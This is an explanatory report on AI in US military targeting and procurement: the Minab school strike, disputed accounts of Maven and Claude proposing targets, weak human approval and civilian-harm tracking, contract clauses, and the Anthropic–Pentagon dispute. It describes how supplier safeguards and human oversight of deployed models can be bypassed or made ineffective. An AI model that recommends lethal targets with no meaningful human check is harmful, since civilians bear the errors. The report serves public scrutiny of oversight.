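### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some earlier counts were as high as 175.

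The Trump administration first tried to blame Iranian forces for the Minab school strike, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separated the two by 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had its own website.

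A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes, one in Minab and one elsewhere (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights. The finding is not a court judgment and does not establish what part software played.

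The allegations about AI come mostly from anonymous officials who described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. Many outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account, but their repetition does not corroborate it. The officials said an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, where the site was still listed as a military facility. An order for an overwhelming opening assault then left less time to finalise targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

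Maven let staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. According to the same officials, nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

Zee News reports that Palantir denied responsibility for the data in Maven and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. Staff may have relied on a check that Palantir had never promised, so that each side left the other to deal with the hazard. This would also be a kind of automation bias that neither aircraft experiment tested, in which people fail to act because no warning appears.

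Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that some people with knowledge of the strike reject the focus on software. It adds that people checking the target using old data would probably not have questioned it unless they compared older satellite images with current ones. A wrong database entry can mislead a person and a program equally, so another approver reading the same entry would have achieved little.

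It is unknown whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only processed an entry people had already put on a list. Accounts of the role of Anthropic's model Claude also conflict. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

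The Department of Defense also has not disclosed who approved the strike, how long that person spent on it, or whether the screen gave the date of the image. A later New York Times report, cited by NDTV, said targeting officials had used a seven-year-old picture that did not show the school. That age is puzzling, because the football pitch was visible in 2018 and should have appeared in a picture from 2019.

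The inquiry's report could answer some of these questions. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July, citing an official with knowledge of the matter, that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. The inquiry's report was still unreleased in mid-October, and The Straits Times reported that senior officials intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

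### What an approval proves

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a September 2026 hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on military AI that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation, especially when supervising several systems at once.

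The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An officer looking at the car on a screen, labelled as a vehicle with a machine gun, might have had the same authority to stop the attack but not have seen the man's panic.

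Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned the commission against focusing on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. Those questions also apply to tools like Maven. Directive 3000.09 sets rules for weapons but not for software that helps to choose targets. A House defence bill would extend it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

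Mysyshyn makes two practical proposals. She wants tests of whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure, and records that let investigators trace a decision afterwards. There would be much more reason to trust an officer's approval if the army could show that its officers reject most of the bad targets they review.

### Can AI make targeting more careful?

Militaries killed people by mistake long before they had AI. Lawfare cites a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. It argues that the real problem lies with the Department of Defense and that AI is a distraction. Removing Maven would not correct an outdated database or make analysts less tired.

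AI might help with both problems. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the Lantos commission that AI can verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Detecting changes was the ability needed at Minab. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Zee News reported that a person familiar with the function had told Bloomberg it had already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many there were, how many were real errors or how many errors it missed, but the claim suggests that the check was possible and that the school was not the only questionable entry.

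Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. This is the clearest figure in Maven's favour and an impressive one, but it measures efficiency and does not show whether fewer civilians would die.

The effect on civilians depends on how a commander uses the time saved. If 20 people can prepare the targets, a headquarters could assign another 100 to look for reasons not to strike them, or it could keep the 20 and ask for more targets. If 20 people split 1,000 targets and worked for 24 hours without a break, they would have less than half an hour for each. Central Command's staffing is not public, and it may have prepared many targets earlier, but the reported order for an overwhelming assault suggests it used the time for more strikes.

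Better records are another possible benefit. A targeting system can automatically store which image an officer saw, how long the file was open and who approved the strike. Investigators of an older strike might have only memories and radio recordings. With such a log, they could tell whether the officer had looked at the building for ten minutes or ten seconds, though not necessarily why a statistical model gave the building a high score, a difficulty Chapa raised at the hearing.

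### Losing the record of civilian harm

Nobody can tell whether AI makes targeting better or worse without knowing how often strikes harm the wrong people. In 2022 the Department of Defense adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 11 objectives, which it was supposed to complete by the end of September 2025. The plan included a common database for incidents and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to analyse them and train staff.

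The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed the plan in May 2026 and found that none of its 11 objectives was complete at the deadline. By February 2025, the Department had mostly completed seven and partly completed the other four. That month, two senior officials separately proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the Department acted as though he had. The Army stopped funding the database, which had been on track to open in October 2025, and the senior committee in charge of the programme did not meet after December 2024.

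The inspector general blamed the 2025 proposals only in part, because slow hiring and weak direction from the committee had already caused delays. The losses are directly relevant to human approval. The Army halted its training for "red teams", whose members challenge the identification of a target, and commands still lacked standard training on cognitive bias. The database was meant to support three of the centre's nine legal purposes.

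The Joint Staff disputed several findings and maintained that the Department was still meeting its legal requirements, though the inspector general said the Joint Staff supplied no new evidence. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). The centre's remaining staff were still working, but most of their work was going unused, according to a July article in The Intercept (2026).

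According to The Intercept's May article, on the day the review came out, the top US commander for the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the military had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The unfunded database could have helped the military corroborate those reports.

This matters for judging AI. For example, an army might carry out 1,000 strikes using its old methods, cut the staff who investigate civilian deaths, and then carry out 1,000 strikes with a new targeting tool.

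| | Old methods | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strikes that hit the wrong target | 20 | 30 |
| Share of those that the army discovers | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong strikes in the army's records | 16 | 9 |

Judging by the records, the tool nearly halved wrong strikes, when it actually increased them by half. With different numbers, the records could hide a real improvement. Suppose the tool had reduced wrong strikes from 20 to 10, and journalists and investigators had discovered half of them before the tool was introduced and all of them after. The army would record ten in each period and conclude that the tool had made no difference.

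At Maven's pace, even a small change in the error rate affects many strikes. Across the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, half a percentage point would mean 65 more or 65 fewer wrong strikes. Feldstein asked the Lantos commission to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of these strikes. Without that verification, neither Maven's critics nor its supporters can show whether it made targeting worse or saved lives.

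Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties should state whether AI contributed to an incident. Current law does not specifically require this. Investigators would have to find the incident, then recover what the software recommended and how the approving officer responded.

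## What happens to the principles when AI is bought?

An officer can see how old a satellite picture is only if the targeting software shows the date, and investigators can read a log only if the software keeps one. Armies settle most of these details when they buy a system. A ministry's principles bind its own staff, but a supplier has to follow them only as far as its contract requires. Whether a system meets the principles therefore depends largely on what buyers write into the contract and whether anyone checks it later.

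### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose an army wants to buy the hypothetical tool that ranks buildings. The purchase begins with a statement of need. If the headquarters asks only for a faster way to find rocket launchers, the request gives nobody a reason to think about the people sheltering in a cellar. If it also asks for a warning whenever a ranked building appears in a database of schools and hospitals, suppliers can design for that from the start, when it is cheapest.

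The contracting office then issues a solicitation, which tells suppliers what to offer and what evidence to send. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) lists questions that American defence buyers now ask, such as what data a supplier will train its model on and whether anyone can audit the result. Some buyers ask for a guarantee that the model will not invent facts in a critical mission, which no seller of a language model could honestly give. A supplier that makes a false claim about accuracy can face a case under the False Claims Act, especially if payment depends on performance.

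Next, the army scores the bids. Suppose it gives half the points to speed of delivery:

| | Maximum | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of delivery | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| Price | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Safety evidence | 20 | 5 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 68 |

Supplier A wins with almost no evidence that its tool is safe, because it makes up the lost points by being quick. If the army had required at least 12 points for safety evidence, Supplier A would have been disqualified.

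The contract must contain whatever the army wants to enforce. A supplier may promise in a sales presentation that 18 of the tool's top 20 buildings will be right, but if the contract specifies only "image analysis software", the army will struggle to reject a tool that gets 12 right. The contract also has to give testers access to the tool and investigators access to its logs.

The army tests the tool before accepting it, perhaps against the earlier target of 180 correct buildings out of 200. The test is much less useful if the supplier picks the images, or if the headquarters has already announced when it will start using the tool.

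The supplier may replace the model months later. The contract should state how much notice the supplier must give, how long the old version stays available and who pays to repeat the test. According to the National Law Review, buyers have not settled whether such a change is a modification outside the scope of the contract or ordinary maintenance. If it is maintenance, the supplier can deliver a very different model without anyone reopening the safety requirements.

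### Unwritten, waived and unchecked requirements

A safety requirement can be missing from a contract because nobody wrote it or because an official waived it. It can also be in the contract but have no effect because nobody checks whether the supplier meets it.

| Gap | In the purchase of the ranking tool | What an auditor finds in the file |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement written | The contract does not mention schools or hospitals | Nothing, so the auditor has to know what should be there |
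| Requirement waived | An official drops the test with decoys so that the tool can enter service in May | A signed decision, if the army kept it |
| Requirement unchecked | The supplier agreed to log the date of every image, and nobody has opened a log | A requirement that the supplier appears to have met |

A waiver can be the right decision. If rockets are landing on the base, the commander may reasonably want an imperfect tool today. Somebody has to decide to grant the waiver, and can explain that decision later. A requirement that nobody checks is more misleading, because officers may rely on a safeguard that does not work.

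### Faster contracts

Most US government purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard clauses. Congress also lets the Department of Defense use "other transactions", agreements that are not legally procurement contracts and are exempt from most of those rules. They suit companies that avoid government paperwork. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI received a prototype agreement of this kind worth up to $200 million. Three months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made other transactions a default choice for software programmes, along with "commercial solutions openings", in which the Department describes a problem and companies propose solutions.

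When an army buys AI through a pitch, the statement of need may shrink to a paragraph, and buyers may judge a demonstration instead of a long proposal. This can be good for safety, since soldiers can see a weak tool fail before the army pays for it. However, a company will normally demonstrate the cases its tool handles well.

The two sides then negotiate the terms. Few are set in advance, so an experienced office can demand logs and repeat tests that no standard clause includes, but an office in a hurry may leave them out. If the prototype succeeds, the Department can often order full production from the same company without another competition. The success criteria agreed for the prototype may then be the last test on which the purchase depends.

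A purchase without competition has no scoring stage. In August 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reported on a memo that ordered defence agencies to find uses for Palantir's software but did not address the justifications required for no-bid awards. The agencies get the product first and write the need for it afterwards, which reverses the usual order. It is harder for them to decide that a tool is unsuitable when they have been told to find a use for it.

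The Department of Defense is shortening even its ordinary rules for buying information technology. Its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* carries out a presidential order under which the regulation should contain only provisions that are "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". The order does not single out safety, but a safety provision that no statute requires must now qualify as essential to sound procurement.

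### What auditors found before 2026

Some of the gaps are older than the current push for speed. In June 2023 GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that the Department of Defense had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, although offices across the Department were already buying it. The Department planned to write some but had set no timeline. The military services had no guidance of their own either, and their officials told GAO that it would help.

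By then the Department's five ethical principles were more than three years old, but a contracting officer who wanted to apply the "traceable" principle to a purchase had to work out alone what to ask for. GAO's finding shows that the Department was relying on individual offices to turn its principles into requirements. Some officers may have done this well, so the finding does not show that any particular system was unsafe.

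In December 2023, GAO reported that the Department of Defense had not defined or identified its AI workforce. This makes it harder to write contract requirements for AI and to check that they are met. A department that does not know which of its staff understand AI cannot easily assign one of them to every acceptance test.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum that directs the Department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and launches seven "pace-setting projects". One is GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project has a single leader, who reports every month and had six months to arrange a first demonstration by users.

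Five of its orders bear directly on purchases:

| Order | Deadline | Effect on a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Put the latest models into service within 30 days of public release | None stated | "A primary procurement criterion" for future models |
| Measure speed of deployment, usage and effect on missions | None stated for the metrics; speed reported monthly | Future funding depends mainly on usage and effect |
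| Set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board | None stated | The board can waive requirements that are not in statute |
| Create benchmarks for models' objectivity | 90 days (9 April) | Also a primary criterion |
| Put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services | 180 days (8 July) | Suppliers can no longer forbid lawful uses |

Hegseth calls only quick delivery of new models and objectivity primary criteria. Buyers may still score reliability, but these two come first. In the scoring example, this would move more points into the row where Supplier A is strong.

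The 30-day period starts when the supplier releases its model to the public, on a date the supplier chooses. The Department's testers therefore cannot plan their month unless the supplier gives them early access. Under the memorandum, the Department's chief digital and AI office must agree on a delivery schedule with suppliers, which could include early access.

The metrics could also affect design. If an office's budget depends on how many people use its tool, it has a reason to remove a warning that slows users down. Measuring the effect on missions could correct for this if it counted wrong recommendations as well as finished tasks, but Hegseth leaves the choice of measures to the AI office.

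One sentence about testing is ambiguous. Hegseth wants to "eliminate blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation and certification", and then lists contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He may want to remove whatever delays testing, which could mean adding staff and improving test ranges. But the phrase "other policies that inhibit" suggests that testing is itself an obstacle. The sentence could therefore support an official who wants to skip a trial or a tester who wants a bigger simulator.

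The Barrier Removal Board makes the stricter reading more important. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also receives the monthly reports on how fast the projects are moving. That official will see the effects of a delay at once, while the harm from a missed fault may appear years later or never. It is unconfirmed whether the board has waived any testing or safety requirement. A published list of its waivers, with the reasons, would be the easiest way to find out how much difference the board has made.

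#### What the memorandum leaves in place

The board cannot set aside the law of armed conflict or statutes, including the act of Congress that requires operational testing before a major weapons programme goes into full production. That act does not cover every AI purchase, because many are too small to count as major programmes or follow a software route that Congress has exempted from that category.

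Statutes can also require the military to adopt AI quickly, and the board could not waive those requirements either. The annual defence act for fiscal year 2026 ordered two pilot programmes that bring commercial AI into military logistics, and gave the Army, Navy and Air Force 90 days to launch others for vehicle maintenance, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*

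Department policy is less secure. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, the policy that requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. The directive has its own waiver rule, which gives the decision to the deputy secretary, so it is unclear whether the board could act in his place. The five ethical principles and the military's system-safety standard are not backed by statutes of their own.

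Hegseth also narrows the meaning of "responsible AI", asking under that heading for models without ideological "tuning" and without suppliers' limits on lawful military use. Neither demand has much to do with the 2020 principles' requirements that a system be explainable and that it can be switched off when it malfunctions. He adds that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the Department than "imperfect alignment". He applies that judgement to the whole Department, although a late update does much less harm in a personnel office than in an air-defence battery, and a bad answer usually does less harm there too.

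Other parts of the memorandum could improve safety. A project called Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation, and the Department's testers have been asking for better simulated ranges. Programme managers must also buy systems with modular designs and documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help. This lets an army remove a faulty model and keep the rest of the system.

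### The "any lawful use" clause in defence contracts

An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's usage policy prohibits. The clause covers which uses are permitted, so a contract can include it and still set a performance requirement, such as that the ranking tool must get 180 of 200 buildings right.

The clause may remove useful warnings along with the limits. Suppose a supplier forbids customers to use its model on infrared video because it has never tested the model on infrared. This is a technical limit, but it also restricts a lawful military use, and the memorandum makes no exception for it. A buyer could keep the information by asking the supplier to list the conditions in which it has tested the model.

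Some defence agreements included terms of this kind well before the July deadline. According to OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard in its deal with the Department after Anthropic had refused it. In May, the Czech site natoaktual.cz summarised a BBC report that agreements with several more companies allowed use for any "lawful operational purposes".

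It is less clear whether the clause has become standard. An undated article on LexBlog, written after the memorandum, described the Department's wording as "not yet publicly released", and it is unconfirmed whether the Department has published it since. Hegseth's order also covers any "contract through which AI services are procured". Read literally, that may exclude other transactions, although the Department can negotiate the clause into them.

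Seeing the standard wording would help because small differences could matter. "Any lawful use" could cover everything the law permits, while "lawful operational purposes" might leave out research or training. A contract may also not specify who decides whether a disputed use is lawful.

### The civilian version

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published three versions of a similar clause in seven months, starting with a draft in March 2026. That draft mirrored measures the Pentagon was considering for its own contracts, according to a Financial Times story carried in Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026).

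GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model. A model that had learned in training to decline certain questions might therefore have continued to decline them.

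The same draft contained some of the update terms that the ranking tool's contract would need. It required a supplier to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakened the model's guardrails. The supplier also had to make a reasonable effort to offer a major new version for 30 days of evaluation before withdrawing the old one. The government could run its own benchmarks on the live system, including safety tests, and stop using it until the supplier fixed a problem. Under Hegseth's memorandum, by comparison, the Department should have a new model in service within 30 days.

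Industry objected to the draft, and GSA replaced it in June. The revised clause limited the government to the purposes and scope of each contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The clause also confirmed that suppliers need not disclose source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or trade secrets. This commercial protection is understandable, but it leaves an agency to test the model without seeing its code or weights.

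GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause still overrides suppliers' commercial terms. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that this includes terms users accept by clicking a button. The clause therefore overrides a supplier's usage policy wherever the two conflict. GSA introduced the clause as a deviation from its existing rules and has yet to carry out a formal rulemaking with public comment, so the wording may change again.

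The GSA's new AI contracting clause still includes some safety terms. Suppliers must give notice of model changes, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes, and a company that builds on another company's model may be responsible even though it does not control it. The system must offer "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight and intervention, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If the system searches for documents or takes several steps, it must show a summary of the steps it recorded, but it does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

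A summary like that would be useful to a military buyer because it could show that the ranking tool had used a picture from 2019 and no hospital database. But the clause governs GSA's purchases, so a defence office that buys directly has to write the requirement itself.

Another rule requires civilian agencies to test "high impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to stop any such use that did not meet the minimum practices. The rule does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, according to Holland & Knight's *Trump Administration Issues AI Memoranda And Executive Order With Government Contracts Impacts*. That legal category includes systems that are integral to weapons. The exclusion makes some sense, because a civilian budget office is badly placed to set tests for a missile. But any such requirements for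 these systems must then come from the Department's own rules, which the Barrier Removal Board can waive.

### Rules for "unbiased" AI

The Department was more specific about bias. On 20 October 2026 its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued templates for buying language models (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The templates implement a 2025 presidential order that models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Tenaglia called compliance with the order mandatory, but defence offices can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase.

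Of the three templates, one helps the office that needs the model choose which documents to demand, another provides wording for the solicitation, and the last provides terms for the contract. If a model's output appears to break the rules, the supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The terms count as material, so the Department has grounds to act against a supplier that refuses to correct a fault.

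Some of this overlaps with safety. Under the order, a truthful model should "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", and a targeting tool that did so would warn its user about an old picture. Buyers can also ask for information about training, evaluations and safeguards. However, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes that the White House budget office's memo behind the templates encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems but does not require them to. It is unclear how the Department's guidance treats such systems.

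The templates show that the Department can turn a broad principle into contract terms that require evidence, set a deadline and provide a remedy. An office buying the ranking tool could do the same, for example by requiring the supplier to explain within 15 days, or sooner, why the tool had listed a school.

The civilian clause moved in the opposite direction. GSA's final version dropped the detailed language on neutrality and requires only that suppliers make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. A company selling the same model to both buyers may have to meet two standards.

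### How the Department rolled out GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Department's most visible AI purchase and one of the seven projects in the memorandum. When it opened, officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini, but ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months to arrive (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits kept Claude off the platform.

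All three models on the platform have clearance for Impact Level 5, the Department's highest authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data. This requirement was written down and checked, but it covers how securely a system stores and handles data, so a cleared chatbot can still summarise a document wrongly. The clearance also falls well short of the memorandum's aim of giving staff leading models "at all classification levels".

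The Department mostly reports how many people use the platform. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) put the number at 1.5 million in June, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put it at almost 1.7 million in early July. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, the Department counts everyone who has opened the platform since its launch, so the total includes anyone who stopped using it after one bad answer.

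Most of the intended uses are modest. ExecutiveGov lists paperwork for the Joint Staff's logistics directorate, market research for buyers and reconciling supply records. Others could matter more, such as planning disaster response. The reports to Congress in Hale's headline are a special case, because members use them to oversee the Department. If a chatbot invents a figure about a weapon's test results and nobody notices, the error weakens one of the few outside checks on that weapon.

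The number of users does not show whether the time a tool saves is worth the errors it introduces, but the Department could easily measure quality. It might sample 500 finished documents a month, have subject experts mark the factual errors, and compare the results with documents staff wrote without the tool. If 30 of the 500 had a serious error, compared with 20 in 500 written without it, the time saved might still be worth it for travel forms, but probably not for reports to Congress.

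### Buying AI in Britain and NATO

British parliamentary committees have criticised the UK Ministry of Defence for buying software badly rather than recklessly. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems concluded that the ministry's procurement was too bureaucratic, lacked accountability and lacked skill in software and data. It also asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, which the government declined to do in February 2024. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee wanted the ministry to treat AI as a core part of its work and to make it easier for smaller and newer companies to sell to it.

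The Lords committee's criticism is a reminder that a slow purchase is not necessarily careful. A ministry can spend three years on paperwork and still have nobody who can judge a supplier's test results.

JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 policy on dependable AI, gives British buyers more written requirements than GAO found in the United States in 2023. Each project team must carry them into its contracts, but it is unconfirmed whether teams do. The best evidence would be the annual statements of ethical assurance that the policy requires. Parliament could ask for an unclassified version showing the number of projects that adapted a requirement and the number that the ministry stopped.

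NATO made its best-known AI purchase in March 2025, when its communications and information agency bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the alliance's military headquarters organisation. NATO announced in April that the purchase had taken six months from when the requirement was set out, making it one of the fastest in its history, and that staff would start using the system within 30 days.

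NATO's quick purchase of Maven was easier to justify than a quick purchase of a new product would be, because American forces had used Maven for years and NATO could learn from their experience before it signed. But the American results may not hold for NATO, whose 32 members keep different databases, use different labels and are reluctant to share some intelligence.

It is unconfirmed whether anyone assessed Maven against NATO's six principles before the alliance bought it. A good acceptance test would have used NATO's own records and included a few sites that had changed since their last entry, to see whether the system or the staff detected the changes.

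## Can a supplier's terms limit how a military uses its AI?

An AI supplier can limit how a military uses its AI by forbidding uses in the contract, training its model to refuse them, or stopping the service. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disputed such limits for much of 2026, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

### How the three levers work

Suppose a supplier provides a language model for the hypothetical tool that ranks buildings. The contract forbids the army to use the model in a weapon that attacks without a person's approval. A staff officer who is short of people then connects the tool's output directly to a group of armed drones.

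The supplier now has the right to complain, and perhaps to end the agreement. But first it has to learn what the officer did, and it cannot see the classified network the tool runs on. Even if someone tells the supplier, it may struggle to prove the breach in court because the evidence is secret.

Training the model to refuse does not solve this. The model receives the same kind of video and radio data as it did the night before, and nothing in the request shows whether the answer will go to a duty officer or a drone. If the supplier trained it to refuse every request to rank targets, it would also refuse the uses that the contract allows. Mass surveillance raises the same difficulty, because a request to summarise one man's phone records looks the same whether an agency is investigating only him or working through a list of ten million people.

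Whether the supplier can withdraw the service depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can close the account in minutes. If the military has a copy on its own network, the copy keeps working, and the supplier can only refuse to provide new versions or renew the contract.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could see very little of what the Department did with Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement, largely from evidence the government did not rebut. The Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

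The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect a harmful request as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and this monitoring cannot change how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the Department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once it is in place. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Department and the cloud providers test before use.

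Anthropic's ban on certain military uses was therefore, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the Minab school strike. He added that such use would not have crossed either of the company's red lines.

### From contract to blacklist

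In mid-2025 Anthropic was a trusted supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department's chief digital and AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

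That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms from December to March. Hegseth's January memorandum required the Department's AI contracts to include "any lawful use" language.

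An overseas operation made the talks harder. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when speaking to a software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Department's record does not show whether the executive's concern about Claude's use was technical, legal or moral. Amodei later told the Department that Anthropic did not object to it.

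Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential to national defence.

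Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code. The government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). The next morning Michael was still sending Amodei contract language, and told him, "I think we are very close here."

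The Department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. It kept using Claude in the war with Iran during that time, and said in September that it had stopped all use of Claude, including in Maven.

Hegseth's announcement went further than the government's lawyers were willing to defend. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that under section 3252, defence contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Department separately instructed them not to.

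### Anthropic's case for its two exceptions

Amodei told the Department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. A model's mistakes do more harm when nobody checks them. If a model picks the wrong target ten times in 1,000, a reviewing officer who catches eight of those mistakes cuts the wrong strikes from ten to two. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so it had good reason to know how the model fails. Amodei presented the limits as advice about those weaknesses and said he was not second-guessing how the Department runs its operations.

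His argument about surveillance applies even when there are no mistakes. He wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an analyst might need five minutes to read one person's public posts. Reading the posts of 250 million people would take more than 10,000 analysts a full year, so nobody had to forbid it. A language model removes that practical limit, but the law stays the same. A promise to act lawfully therefore protects people less than it did when Congress wrote the rules.

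The reliability argument supports a performance test better than a fixed ban. If a later model passed realistic trials, Anthropic would have to lift the restriction or find another reason for it. The company also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its objection was never only technical. Many people may share those values on surveillance, but they did not choose Anthropic to write the rules.

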